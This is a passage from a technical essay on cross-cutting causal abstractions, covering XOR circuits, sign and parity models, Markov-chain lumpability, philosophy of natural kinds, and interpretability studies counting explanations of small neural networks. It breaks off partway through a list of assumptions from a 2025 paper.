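The same two abstractions fail under Beckers and Halpern's printed rule, because each leaves out variables that affect the output. For the left-first algorithm, fixing h₂ counts as no intervention, since every combination of a, b, c, h₁ and y remains possible. But when all inputs are 0, fixing h₂ at 1 changes y from 0 to 1. Fixing h₁ at 1 causes the same problem for the right-first algorithm.

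Computing the right function is not enough for an algorithm to be valid. Consider another circuit for the same function, with h₁ = a XOR b, h₂ = c and y = h₁ XOR h₂. The left-first algorithm is a valid abstraction of it, with P aligned to h₁. The right-first algorithm is not, because nothing between the inputs and the output carries b XOR c. The inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both set h₁ and h₂ to 0, but b XOR c is 0 for one and 1 for the other. So the three-part circuit supports both algorithms because of how it is wired, and not just because XOR can be done in any order. (These checks on the two circuits are calculations from the definitions.)

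The printed rule allows two abstractions to keep different variables if the variables each one ignores have no effect on those it keeps. In Beckers and Halpern's grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, which do not affect one another, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Taken separately, each count is a constructive abstraction, even under the printed rule. Suppose three grids each have one black pixel, in the upper left of the first, the upper right of the second and the lower left of the third. The upper-half count merges the first grid with the second and separates it from the third, while the left-half count does the reverse. The counts therefore cross-cut, even though their clusters share a quarter of the grid.

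### Clusters that depend on the state

In the examples so far, each high-level variable always summarises the same low-level ones. Fluids are harder because particles keep moving in and out of any given region. John Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* contrasts two descriptions of a system of colliding particles. The Lagrangian description records the position and momentum of each particle. The Eulerian description records how much mass and momentum is at each fixed location.

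Wentworth calls the two descriptions equivalent, which is true except that the Eulerian description doesn't record which particle is which, so it stays the same if two particles of equal mass trade positions and momenta. He is interested in how the connections between variables differ. Any two particles might collide, so we have to check each one against all the others, whereas the mass and momentum at a place depend only on what was recently nearby.

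Coarser versions of the two descriptions can cross-cut. For example, put two particles, p and q, on a ring of three places, numbered clockwise, and let each move one place clockwise at every step. (This model and the checks on it are calculations from the definitions.)

- Following: keep the position of p at each step, and ignore q.
- Watching: keep the number of particles at each of the three places, as one list per step, and ignore which particle is which.

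Both abstractions are valid, because the position of p determines where it goes next and the list of counts shifts round by one place at each step. They cross-cut because each merges a pair of histories that the other separates. Watching merges the history in which p starts at place 1 and q at place 2 with the one in which they swap starting places, but following p separates these two. If p starts at place 1 in both histories, while q starts at place 2 in one and at place 3 in the other, following p merges the histories and watching separates them.

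A model of p alone works here because the particles never interact. If they could collide, it would not predict p's path for every starting position of q.

The watching abstraction uses one variable per step for the whole list of counts, and its cluster contains both particles. Constructive abstraction fails for a fluid model, which has a separate variable for each place. The count at place 1 depends on p when p is there and on q when q is there, so the particles can't be divided among the places in advance. Many interventions also lose their meaning. For instance, we can't "empty place 1" by fixing p, because q could still be there, and fixing both particles determines the other counts too.

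Wentworth used the fluid example to argue that Beckers and Halpern were probably wrong to conjecture that suitable strong abstractions are all constructive. He suggested that the conjecture might hold if the clusters could depend on the variables' values. A commenter under the post, apparently Wentworth himself, later conceded that going from particles to a fluid isn't a τ-abstraction and gave another counterexample, in which the low-level model scrambles a set of variables according to a permutation and the high-level model unscrambles them. This has the same structure as the earlier example of a switch that determines which of two storage places holds which bit.

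### Three relations that look similar

Two researchers may describe the same network differently because their descriptions cross-cut, but there are other possible explanations. If both descriptions are valid abstractions, the test with pairs of states distinguishes most of these explanations.

| Relation between A and B | Is there a pair that A separates and B merges? | Is there a pair that B separates and A merges? |
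|---|---|---|
| A is finer | Yes | No |
| B is finer | No | Yes |
| Relabelling | No | No |
| Cross-cutting | Yes | Yes |

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a computer described as hardware operating on bits of memory or, in less detail, as the assembly code that the hardware runs. The multiplication model has a simpler example. Keeping each number's remainder on division by ten is a valid abstraction, and it refines parity because the remainder shows whether the number is even. It doesn't refine the sign model, since 3 and −7 have the same remainder but different signs, and the sign model doesn't refine it either. The remainder model has more values than both, yet it refines parity and cross-cuts sign, so counting the values or variables in two abstractions doesn't tell us whether they are nested.

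Failing to find a pair that one abstraction separates and the other merges does not prove that none exists. If we sample only positive numbers, parity separates many pairs that sign merges, and sign separates none, so parity looks finer than sign. Adding a negative odd number to the sample corrects this, because sign separates it from the positive odd numbers and parity does not.

Writing parity as "even" and "odd" instead of 0 and 1 is a relabelling and merges exactly the same states. A rotation of the hidden variables is also a relabelling if we allow arbitrary one-to-one maps. The two XOR algorithms are not relabellings of each other, even though exchanging the names a and c turns the left-first equations into the right-first ones. A relabelling also has to fit the maps from the circuit, and the input a is the same bit in both alignments, so renaming it c would make the high-level model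 describe the wrong input.

Two valid abstractions can't make conflicting predictions about the same low-level intervention. The two-route condition means that both predictions describe the same low-level outcome, so they must agree about anything that both models keep. If they disagree, at least one model is invalid, as is the model of the maximum network that keeps only which input is larger.

Cross-cutting abstractions can appear to conflict when an intervention is worded loosely. Suppose the inputs to the three-part XOR circuit are (0, 0, 1), and someone sets "the intermediate result" to 1. The left-first algorithm predicts an output of 1 XOR 1 = 0, and the right-first algorithm predicts 0 XOR 1 = 1. Both predictions are correct, but they are about different interventions. The intermediate result in the left-first algorithm is h₁, and fixing h₁ at 1 in the circuit gives 0. In the right-first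 algorithm it is h₂, and fixing h₂ at 1 gives 1.

### Cross-classifying categories in the sciences

Philosophers of science similarly debate whether scientific categories can cross-cut one another. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, argues against what he calls the hierarchic thesis, that two natural kinds can overlap only if one contains the other. His main counterexample is the pair "parasite" and "insect". Fleas and tapeworms are parasites, fleas and flies are insects, and neither category contains all three.

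The test with pairs of states doesn't carry over to single categories, although the two cases look alike. Organisms can be sorted into insects and non-insects, or into animals and non-animals. The animal sorting merges a flea with a dog and separates the dog from an oak, while the insect sorting does the opposite. The two sortings therefore pass the test, yet the categories are nested, because every insect is an animal. Two single categories cross-cut when some things belong to both, some only to the first, and some only to the second.

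The test does fit whole classification schemes, and Khalidi gives several examples. The phases solid, liquid and gas cut across the chemical elements. Solid and liquid iron are the same element in different phases, while solid iron and solid copper are different elements in the same phase. Similarly, the stages larva, pupa and imago (the adult insect) cut across species. In *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*, Khalidi also discusses classifying atoms by atomic number and by mass. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 have the same atomic number but differ in mass, while carbon-14 and nitrogen-14 have nearly the same mass but different atomic numbers.

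The philosopher Ian Hacking accepted that categories such as "poison" cut across others, but he denied that they are "real kinds", because poisons have little in common beyond being poisonous. Khalidi replies that parasites do have more in common than being parasitic. For example, parasitologists have found that particular triggers start each stage of a parasite's development, which is not part of the meaning of "parasite".

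Hacking also suggested that when two schemes of real kinds cross, they belong to rival theories that can't be translated into each other. Khalidi agrees that they can't be translated but denies that they are rivals, because they serve different interests. For example, zoologists classify organisms by descent, while parasitologists classify them by how they currently live with other organisms. Classical and relativistic mechanics did compete, because they served roughly the same interests. Khalidi adds that a scheme must still explain and predict, whatever interest it serves. Similarly, in causal abstraction, researchers choose which variables to keep, but whether the result is valid depends on the two-route condition.

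The explanation in terms of interests doesn't fit the XOR circuit very well. Both algorithms explain the same thing, how this circuit computes this function, yet they don't conflict. If the choice between fixing h₁ and fixing h₂ counted as a difference of interest, almost any difference between two models would too. The circuit suggests that cross-cutting descriptions can be true together even when people want them for the same purpose.

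*Complexity Begets Crosscutting, Dooms Hierarchy* (Havstad, 2020) separates two claims in the traditional picture of natural kinds: that there is only one taxonomy of them, and that its kinds are nested. Applied to abstractions, the nesting claim alone would allow several valid descriptions of a system, as long as each was a coarser version of the one before. The sign and parity models show that even this weaker claim fails.

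Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, makes an older argument about cross-classification between levels. He argues that sciences such as psychology and economics need not reduce to physics, even if every event they describe is physical. People can pay with wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or cheques, and a physical description that covered all such payments would be a long list of unrelated alternatives, but economics can still make useful generalisations about them. He suggests that the nervous system may similarly have a functional organisation that "cross cuts its neurological organization", so that different neural structures can serve the same psychological function.

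That explanation establishes only one of the two conditions for cross-cutting. If different structures serve the same function, psychology merges states that neurology separates, but this would also be true if psychology were simply coarser. Cross-cutting also requires psychology to separate some states that neurology merges. Fodor's argument against reduction doesn't depend on this second condition, because it needs only special-science kinds that match no physical kind. His economic example can still illustrate the condition. Handing over a string of shells may be a payment on one occasion and a gift on another, even if the shells and the movements are physically alike.

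The two occasions still differ physically, for instance in what the people involved have agreed. A complete physical description would include that difference, so economics is coarser than the complete description. But economics can cut across the kinds that physicists use in their laws, which also leave out most of the detail. Economics and these physical kinds are then related in the same way as the sign and parity models, which are both coarser than the multiplication model and cross-cut each other. Fodor also requires scientific kinds to support generalisations about what would have happened in other circumstances, which is close to requiring that an abstraction hold under interventions. He was still cautious about the idea much later. In a 1998 passage quoted in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (Loewer, 2009), he writes that it "would not be entirely surprising" if higher-level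 theories cross-classified the taxonomy of physics, then adds that it may be too soon to tell.

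## Whether cross-cutting abstractions can be combined

Any two abstractions of a low-level model have that model as a common refinement and the model with no variables as a common coarsening, but neither is much use. For a cross-cutting pair, we want to know whether a model simpler than the low-level one refines both, and whether a model that still makes predictions coarsens both.

The two abstractions' partitions of the low-level states give a candidate common refinement and a candidate common coarsening. The refinement merges two states only if both abstractions merge them. The coarsening merges two states if they are linked by a chain of states in which every neighbouring pair is merged by at least one of the abstractions. We then have to check whether a valid model exists for each candidate.

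For the sign and parity of multiplied numbers, the candidate refinement sorts numbers into five kinds: negative odd, negative even, zero (which is even), positive even and positive odd. The kinds of X and Y determine the kind of Z. For example, a negative odd number times a positive even one is negative and even. Replacing each number with its kind therefore gives a valid model that refines both abstractions and is far simpler than the full one. The coarsening, however, is empty, because chains of merged values link all the numbers and leave each variable with only one value. For example, parity merges 1 with −1, sign merges −1 with −2, and parity merges −2 with 0 and 2.

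In the three-part XOR circuit, the candidate refinement keeps both intermediate variables and drops only h₃:

h₁ = a XOR b  h₂ = b XOR c  y = h₁ XOR h₂ XOR b

This is a valid abstraction under the definition of Geiger and colleagues. Dropping h₂ from it gives the left-first algorithm, and dropping h₁ gives the right-first one. It also covers interventions on h₁ and h₂ together, which neither algorithm does. If all inputs are 0, fixing either h₁ or h₂ at 1 makes the output 1, but fixing both at 1 makes it 0. So the circuit computes both partial results and combines them with b, rather than using one order or the other. The coarsening keeps only the inputs and the output, with y = a XOR b XOR c, so the two algorithms share only the function they compute.

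The table adds two other pairs from earlier sections. All four rows are calculations from the definitions.

| Cross-cutting pair | Coarsest common refinement | Simpler than the full model? | Finest common coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and parity | One five-valued variable for each number | Yes | Empty |
| Left-first and right-first XOR | Inputs, h₁, h₂ and output | Yes | Input-output function |
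| First bit and second bit, independent | Both bits | No | Empty |
| Position of particle p, and number of particles at each place | Positions of both particles | No | Empty |

In the last row, the counts and the position of p determine the position of q. A common refinement also differs from a mixture of algorithms, in which each algorithm applies to only some of the inputs.

### When both candidates are valid

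Suppose two abstractions keep the same variables and differ only in which values they merge, as sign and parity do. If the low-level model is deterministic and has no feedback loops, and both maps cover every value, then both candidates are valid.

To prove this, we first turn validity into a condition on each equation. Let f compute one variable from the others, and let x and x′ be two settings of those others. If an abstraction merges each value in x with the corresponding value in x′, then fixing the others at x and fixing them at x′ are the same high-level intervention. A valid abstraction must therefore also merge f(x) with f(x′). Conversely, if every equation meets this condition, the merged inputs of each equation determine its merged output. We can then go through the variables in causal order to show that the two levels agree under every intervention. Xia and Bareinboim call this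 the abstract invariance condition and prove that constructive abstractions must satisfy it.

- **Common refinement.** Suppose both abstractions merge x with x′. Since each is valid, each merges f(x) with f(x′). The candidate refinement therefore merges them too.
- **Common coarsening.** Suppose a chain links each value in x to the corresponding value in x′. Go from x to x′ by changing one variable at a time, one link at a time. At each step, one of the abstractions merges the old setting with the new one, so it also merges the old value of f with the new one. These values form a chain from f(x) to f(x′), so the candidate coarsening merges the two.

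This argument is standard in algebra. An equivalence relation that respects a set of operations in this way is called a congruence. The congruences of an algebra form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns applied the same idea to sequential machines, which move from state to state in response to inputs, in *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines* (1966). They studied partitions of a machine's states for which the current block and the input determine the next block. If the only common refinement of two such partitions is the full machine, two smaller machines running in parallel can replace it. For example, a counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then restarts can be replaced by a two-state counter that tracks parity and a three-state counter that tracks the remainder on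 division by three. The partitions by parity and by remainder cross-cut, and together they determine the count. A cross-cutting pair can therefore be informative even if its common refinement is no simpler than the full model, because the pair may split that model into independent parts.

### What changes when the variables differ

If two abstractions only drop variables, without merging any values, the candidate refinement and coarsening are both still valid under the definition of Geiger and colleagues. The refinement keeps every variable that either abstraction keeps, and the coarsening keeps only those that both keep. The XOR circuit is an example.

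Dropping variables and merging values at the same time can fail. Suppose X is an input bit, M is a switch that stays at 0 unless an intervention changes it, and Y is the logical AND of X and M.

- One abstraction keeps Y, ignores M, and merges the two values of X. It is valid because Y is always 0 when nobody touches M.
- The other keeps M, ignores Y, and also merges the two values of X. It is valid because X has no effect on M.

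The candidate refinement, which keeps M and Y and merges the values of X, is not valid. Fixing M at 1 makes Y equal X, so the merged values of X lead to different values of Y. Any valid common refinement must therefore separate the values of X, although neither abstraction does, and this makes it the full model.

*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) considers ways of grouping the variables of a causal graph so that the graph of groups has no feedback loops. According to the paper, Madaleno and colleagues proved that these groupings form a lattice. The coarsest common refinement of two groupings is the same as for ordinary partitions, but their finest common coarsening may have to be coarser to avoid loops.

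Two groupings of variables can each be free of loops but create one when combined. This happens in a graph with only two arrows, a → b and c → d. Grouping a with d gives c → {a, d} → b, and grouping b with c gives a → {b, c} → d, neither of which has a loop. If we do both, a → b becomes an arrow from {a, d} to {b, c}, and c → d becomes an arrow back. The only coarser grouping without a loop puts all four variables together. Geiger and colleagues allow models with loops, so this problem doesn't arise under their definition.

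### Two coins that can't be combined

The proof above also needs the equations to be deterministic. Suppose X is either s or s′, and Y is a pair of digits chosen at random:

| X | Possible values of Y, equally likely | Chance that the first digit is 1 | Chance that the second digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 00 or 11 | ½ | ½ |
| s′ | 01 or 10 | ½ | ½ |

One abstraction keeps only the first digit of Y, and the other keeps only the second. Each digit is a fair coin under any intervention on X, so a model with a single fair coin is an exact transformation under either abstraction. Fixing X corresponds to no intervention in the single-coin model, and fixing Y corresponds to fixing the coin to the digit that was kept.

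The candidate refinement keeps both digits and drops X. Fixing X at s gives 00 or 11, and fixing it at s′ gives 01 or 10. Both interventions must correspond to doing nothing in the candidate model, because any intervention on the digits would make at least one of them certain. But doing nothing gives only one distribution, so the combined model is not an exact transformation, even though each one-digit model is. Keeping both digits requires keeping X too, which restores the full model. The digits agree exactly when X is s, so together they reveal X although neither does alone, as when cryptographers split a secret into two shares.

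The proof for deterministic models doesn't carry over because each abstraction now only has to match the distribution of its own digit, and these two distributions don't determine how often the digits agree.

Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations require agreement for every setting of the outside inputs, so they exclude this case before the single-digit models are combined. Suppose the coin C is the outside input that fixes the first digit, so the second digit equals C under s and 1 − C under s′. When C is 0, the second digit is 0 if X is fixed at s and 1 if X is fixed at s′. A model of the second digit alone can't produce both results, so it is not a uniform transformation, although the first-digit model still is. If the coin fixed the second digit instead, the first-digit model would fail. At least one of the two models has to fail, because if neither digit changed with X under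 any setting of the outside inputs, the pair couldn't change either.

A trained neural network is usually deterministic given its input. Researchers can still run into the same problem if they treat variation between inputs as random and compare only the distributions of outputs.

### Lumping the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) credits Kemeny and Snell with the concept of lumpability. A chain is lumpable if we can group its states so that the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain. For strong lumpability, which doesn't depend on where the chain starts, all the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving into any given group. According to *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026), researchers in concurrent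 computing call the corresponding equivalence relation a bisimulation.

The finest common coarsening of two strongly lumpable groupings is strongly lumpable. Each of its groups is a union of groups from either original grouping, so two states that either grouping merges have the same probability of moving into each of the larger groups. Any two states in the same larger group are connected by a sequence of states in which one of the original groupings merges each consecutive pair. These probabilities are therefore the same for every state in the sequence, including the first and last.

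The common refinement can fail for Markov chains, as a version of the two-digit example shows. The chain's state consists of X and the two digits. At each step the current X decides whether the new digits agree, and then a fair coin sets a new X. Each digit on its own is a series of fair coin flips, so grouping states by either digit is strongly lumpable. Grouping them by both digits is not, because two states with the same digits but different X lead to different pairs at the next step. The common coarsening is safe for Markov chains, whereas for loop-free groupings of a causal graph the refinement is safe and the coarsening may fail.

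Given two strongly lumped chains with a common coarsening, we can always build a chain that combines them, a result that *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* attributes to Edalat. For the two digits, one such chain flips two independent fair coins at every step. It gives each digit the right behaviour, but it makes all four pairs equally likely whatever X is, so it doesn't describe the system that the digits came from. A model that fits both abstractions is therefore not necessarily an abstraction of the original system.

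### A lattice of macroscopic levels

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues (2024) use lumpability to ask which large-scale descriptions of a complex system are self-contained, as software is when its behaviour doesn't depend on details of the hardware. They call a description informationally closed if knowing the system's microscopic history doesn't improve predictions of the description's future beyond what its own history allows. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call causal closure, under which the description captures every distinction that matters for its future.

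They also state that the closed descriptions form a sublattice of the lattice of all descriptions. In the usual sense of "sublattice", this would mean that the common refinement of two closed descriptions is always closed. They assert this in their proof without checking it, and the chain of digits appears to be a counterexample. Each digit is closed, because even complete knowledge of the past doesn't help predict its next flip. The pair is not closed, because all four of its values are equally likely at the next step given only the history of the digits, but also knowing X rules out two of them. The only closed description that keeps both digits is the full chain.

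One possible reply is that the digits are just noise. Rosas and colleagues themselves regard a closed description of pure noise as computationally trivial, and they prefer a different lattice, in which they first merge all histories that lead to the same predictions. But a small change to the example removes this objection. Let each digit keep its value from one step to the next unless it flips, and let X decide how the flips go together:

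- Under s, both digits flip with probability 0.3, and otherwise neither does.
- Under s′, only the first flips with probability 0.3, only the second flips with probability 0.3, and otherwise neither does.

Each digit now flips with probability 0.3 whatever X is, so each is still strongly lumpable on its own. All eight states lead to different predictions, so the initial merging has no effect. The pair still isn't lumpable, because both digits can flip together under s but not under s′.

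This correction leaves most of their hierarchy intact. The strongly lumpable groupings of a finite chain still form a lattice, because for any two of them we can take the finest common coarsening of all the lumpable groupings that refine both. This gives the coarsest lumpable common refinement, which may be finer than the grouping we get by combining the two descriptions directly.

A combination can also be closed when its parts are not. Rosas and colleagues discuss a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron's next state depends on how closely the current activity matches each stored pattern. The full list of matches is closed because it determines the probabilities of every neuron's next state. A single match is generally not closed, since the other matches also affect how it changes.

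### Overlapping clusters

Beckers and Halpern's pixel grid shows another way a combination can fail. The upper-half and left-half counts are each valid abstractions, but we can't set them independently. On a 2 × 2 grid, each count can be 0, 1 or 2, but only seven of the nine pairs are possible. If both upper pixels are black, the left half contains at least one black pixel, so an upper count of 2 can't occur with a left count of 0. For the same reason, an upper count of 0 can't occur with a left count of 2. On the 100 × 100 grid, the counts can't differ by more than 2,500.

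A high-level model with two separate variables would therefore include interventions that no setting of the pixels can carry out. Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that set both counts together, which gives a τ-abstraction but not a strong one. They note that a single count of all the black pixels in the upper and left halves taken together gives a strong abstraction. But this count isn't a common refinement, because it doesn't determine either of the original counts.

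There are at least two ways to keep both counts. One is to use a single variable whose values are the possible pairs of counts, like the five-valued variable for sign and parity. On the 2 × 2 grid, this variable has seven values. It keeps exactly the information in the two counts, but no intervention on it fixes only one of them.

The other option is to count the black pixels separately in the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quadrants. These quadrants don't overlap, so every combination of counts is possible. Adding the two upper counts gives the upper total, and adding the two left counts gives the left total. To fix the upper total alone, we can fix the two upper counts and leave the lower-left count free. The quadrant counts contain slightly more detail than the two totals. For example, both totals are 1 when the only black pixel in the three quadrants is in the upper left, but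 also when there is one in the upper right and one in the lower left. If a refinement has to preserve interventions as well as states, quadrant counts are the coarsest option. On the 2 × 2 grid they are the values of three of the four pixels, but on the large grid three numbers replace 7,500 pixels.

The common coarsening of the two totals contains no information about the grid, because we can get from any grid to any other by a series of changes that each preserve at least one of the totals.

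Overlap also creates correlations that the causes in a high-level model can't explain. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves, for linear models, that if the clusters of two high-level variables overlap, the high-level model is not causally sufficient, meaning it leaves out a common cause. For example, if each pixel is independently black with probability ½, the two totals have a correlation of 0.5 because they share half their pixels, even though neither total causes the other. The three quadrant counts, by contrast, are independent.

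### Reduced products in program analysis

Cross-cutting abstractions are easier to combine in abstract interpretation, the method of checking software mentioned in the previous section. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the reduced product for this purpose in *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks* (1979). It runs two analyses together and uses each to make the other more precise. Suppose one analysis shows that n is at least zero and the other shows that n is odd. Zero is even, so n must be positive, and the program can safely take its logarithm. Neither analysis is enough to show this alone. The reduced product replaces "at least zero, and odd" with "positive, and odd", and marks "zero, and odd" as impossible. Applied to the pixel totals, it would rule out the same two pairs.

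This always works because the analyses only have to be sound, meaning that each description must include every value that can occur but may include others. If two descriptions both include the true value, so does their overlap. Causal abstraction instead requires a model to give the exact result of each intervention, or its exact distribution. In the two-digit example, "either digit can be 0 or 1" is a sound description for both values of X, but isn't enough for a causal model that keeps both digits.

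Buchholz and colleagues define a product of causal models that also differs from a common refinement. In their product, neither part has a causal effect on the other, and every combination of their states is possible. This is right for two independent bits, but for sign and parity it would add an odd zero, which is impossible, and for the pixel totals it would add the impossible pairs.

They also prove that if a deterministic map reaches every state of a coarser model, at most one causal structure on those states can make the map a valid abstraction. So if a candidate combination fails under their definition, choosing different equations won't help. We have to change the map, for instance by keeping X along with the two digits.

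### Coarse descriptions without equations

Another way to get more combinations is to allow a wider class of high-level models. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, study models that list each individual's outcome under each intervention, without equations to generate the outcomes. Statisticians call these outcomes potential outcomes. The causal models discussed so far are structural models. Every structural model produces such a list, but some lists don't come from any structural model.

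In one of their examples, X can be 0, 1 or 2, and Y can be 0 or 1. If nobody intervenes, X is 1 and Y is 1. If someone fixes X at 2, Y becomes 0. Merging the values 1 and 2 into "1 or 2" gives this coarse list:

- Without an intervention, X is "1 or 2" and Y is 1.
- If someone fixes X at "1 or 2", Y is 0.

No structural model can produce this list, because fixing a variable at the value it already has must leave everything else unchanged. Ibeling and Icard call this principle composition. The coarse list is still a correct translation of the detailed one, which doesn't include what happens when someone fixes X at 1. If we added that Y stays at 1 in that case, the coarse list would have to give Y two different values under the same intervention, so no valid coarse list would exist either.

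Every list of potential outcomes is provably a constructive abstraction of some list that a structural model can produce. A coarse description that violates composition may therefore result from merging values that have different effects. For example, medical researchers often record only whether a patient took aspirin, which merges the different doses. This is safe if every dose would have the same outcome for that patient.

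The same problem can appear when we combine two ordinary structural models. In an extension calculated from the definitions, X has a fourth value, 3, which no listed intervention sets. One abstraction merges 3 with 1, and its equation gives Y = 1 for both. The other merges 3 with 2, and its equation gives Y = 0 for both. Both abstractions match every intervention on the list, and they cross-cut because each merges a pair of values that the other separates. Their candidate coarsening merges 1, 2 and 3, which gives the same coarse list as before, with "1, 2 or 3" in place of "1 or 2". This list of outcomes is correct, but no structural model can produce it.

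The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the chain from 1 to 2 passes through an untested value. If X were fixed at 3, Y would be either 1 or 0, and either result would show that one of the two abstractions is invalid. Experiments on neural networks usually test only a sample of the possible swaps, so two algorithms that fit all the tested swaps may appear to cross-cut just because they group untested activations differently.

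## What experiments on neural networks have found

In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can test almost every possibility instead of a sample of swaps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute logic gates, and found that the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability almost never narrowed the possible explanations to one.

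### Counting explanations of small networks

Their first network has two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then searched in two ways for explanations of how it does so.

The circuit-first search looks for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still computes XOR when everything else is deleted. It then assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit, layer by layer, so the gates fit the activations. The algorithm-first search starts from a formula for XOR, such as "at least one, and not both", and tries to match each gate in the formula to a group of neurons. A match is perfect if the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% for every gate.

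The algorithm-first search considered only two candidate formulas and found 159 perfect mappings that also passed a minimality filter, including some for each formula. The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on various gates and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations per network rose steeply with width:

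| Search | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network and never assigned one gate to several neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

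When a network was trained on several gates at once, with one output for each, the counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. Beyond four, the changes were not statistically significant. This fits the authors' expectation that a network with more to do uses its neurons more efficiently. With noisy training inputs, the average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training isn't the source of the problem, since untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

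A larger test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. Its last layers form a small network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. This small network has 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to any circuit that reproduces the earlier layers, including those layers in full, so the whole network also has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

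### Which of these explanations can hold together

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition covers relabellings, nested abstractions, cross-cutting abstractions, and pairs in which one explanation is wrong, so their counts of incompatible explanations don't separate these cases.

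The minimality filter removes only some of the duplicates. According to the paper, a mapping is minimal if no other has "larger images", which seems to contradict the word "minimal". In the paper's listed examples, every gate is matched to a single neuron, so the filter probably removes mappings that add unneeded neurons to a group that already works. The filter doesn't seem to compare mappings of different formulas.

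An appendix lists some explanations of another XOR network in full. The sorting below covers a few of them and was worked out by hand from those lists.

Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings, with twelve mappings between them. Two of the formulas are short:

- (not both) and (at least one)
- not (both or neither)

These are the same formula with 0 and 1 exchanged in the intermediate variables, and they use the same neurons. The other two formulas are longer and form a similar pair. So there are only six distinct mappings, each counted twice under different labels.

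The short formula has two mappings. Both read "not both" from the second neuron of the first hidden layer, but one reads "at least one" from the third neuron and the other reads it from the first. By the test with pairs of states, these mappings cross-cut, because each uses a neuron that the other does not. The longer formula requires "at least one" twice, and its mappings read it once from the first neuron and once from the third. The longer formula therefore looks like a common refinement of the short formula's two mappings.

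However, the three accounts disagree when swaps give the first and third neurons activations from different inputs. In the table, the second neuron has an activation that means "not both".

| First neuron | Third neuron | Short formula, using the third | Short formula, using the first | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | At least one | 1 | 0 | 0 |

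The network has only one output in each state, so at most one of the three accounts is a valid abstraction. The two versions of the short formula can both have perfect IIA because the paper defines IIA using swaps of one variable at a time, and these versions need only conflict when two neurons are swapped together. The longer formula is harder to explain. If the inputs are (0, 0) and the first neuron takes its value from (1, 0), the longer formula predicts 0, while the short formula that uses the first neuron predicts 1. These predictions conflict after a single swap, so the two formulas can't both have perfect IIA under the paper's definition. Either the list contains a mistake or the search tested fewer swaps than the definition requires.

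The appendix also lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Each interpretation assigns every neuron a gate and a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. There are only six sets of thresholds, with four choices of gates for each. The four choices agree on every ordinary run. For example, let P mean "not both" and Q mean "neither". In one interpretation, a certain neuron computes "P or Q", and in another it computes P alone. These differ only if P is 0 and Q is 1, which no input produces. A swap can produce this combination and show which gate is right.

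The interpretations also differ in their thresholds. In this circuit, the activations of both neurons in the first hidden layer fall as the number of inputs equal to 1 rises from zero to two. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron's threshold separates the activations for one such input from those for two, and the second neuron's separates zero from one. In the other half, the thresholds are reversed. The two halves cross-cut each other as sign and parity do, and a variable for the number of ones would refine both.

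But they can't both be valid. If they were, their common coarsening would be valid too, by the argument in the previous section. That coarsening merges all the values of both neurons, so the output would have nothing left to depend on. We can decide between them by giving the first neuron its activation for (1, 0) and the second its activation for (0, 0). The first half of the interpretations predict an output of 0, as in an ordinary run on (0, 0), while the others predict 1, as in a run on (1, 0).

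Applying the same reasoning to the second hidden layer leaves at most two of the 24 interpretations. If two remain, they differ only in how they divide the activations of a neuron that doesn't affect the output in any of these swaps.

One circuit and one list of mappings are too little evidence to estimate how many of the 910,000 explanations would pass further tests, but they show that the counts don't measure the number of valid cross-cutting abstractions. Finding those abstractions requires discarding every explanation that fails when several neurons are swapped together, then running the test in both directions on each remaining pair. For the 159 mappings, this means testing at most 12,561 pairs, which is feasible for networks of this size.

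Méloux and colleagues note that IIA does not fully implement causal abstraction. In their view, causal abstraction must account for every low-level state, and leaving out a component needs a causal justification. This view is closer to Beckers and Halpern's definition than to that of Geiger and colleagues, which allows partial maps and ignored variables. But even the more permissive definition covers interventions on several variables at once.

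### Alignment maps without restrictions

When a quantity is spread across many neurons, researchers usually apply an invertible map to a layer's activations before swapping anything. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

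- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations of that layer lead to that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
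- The network performs the task correctly.

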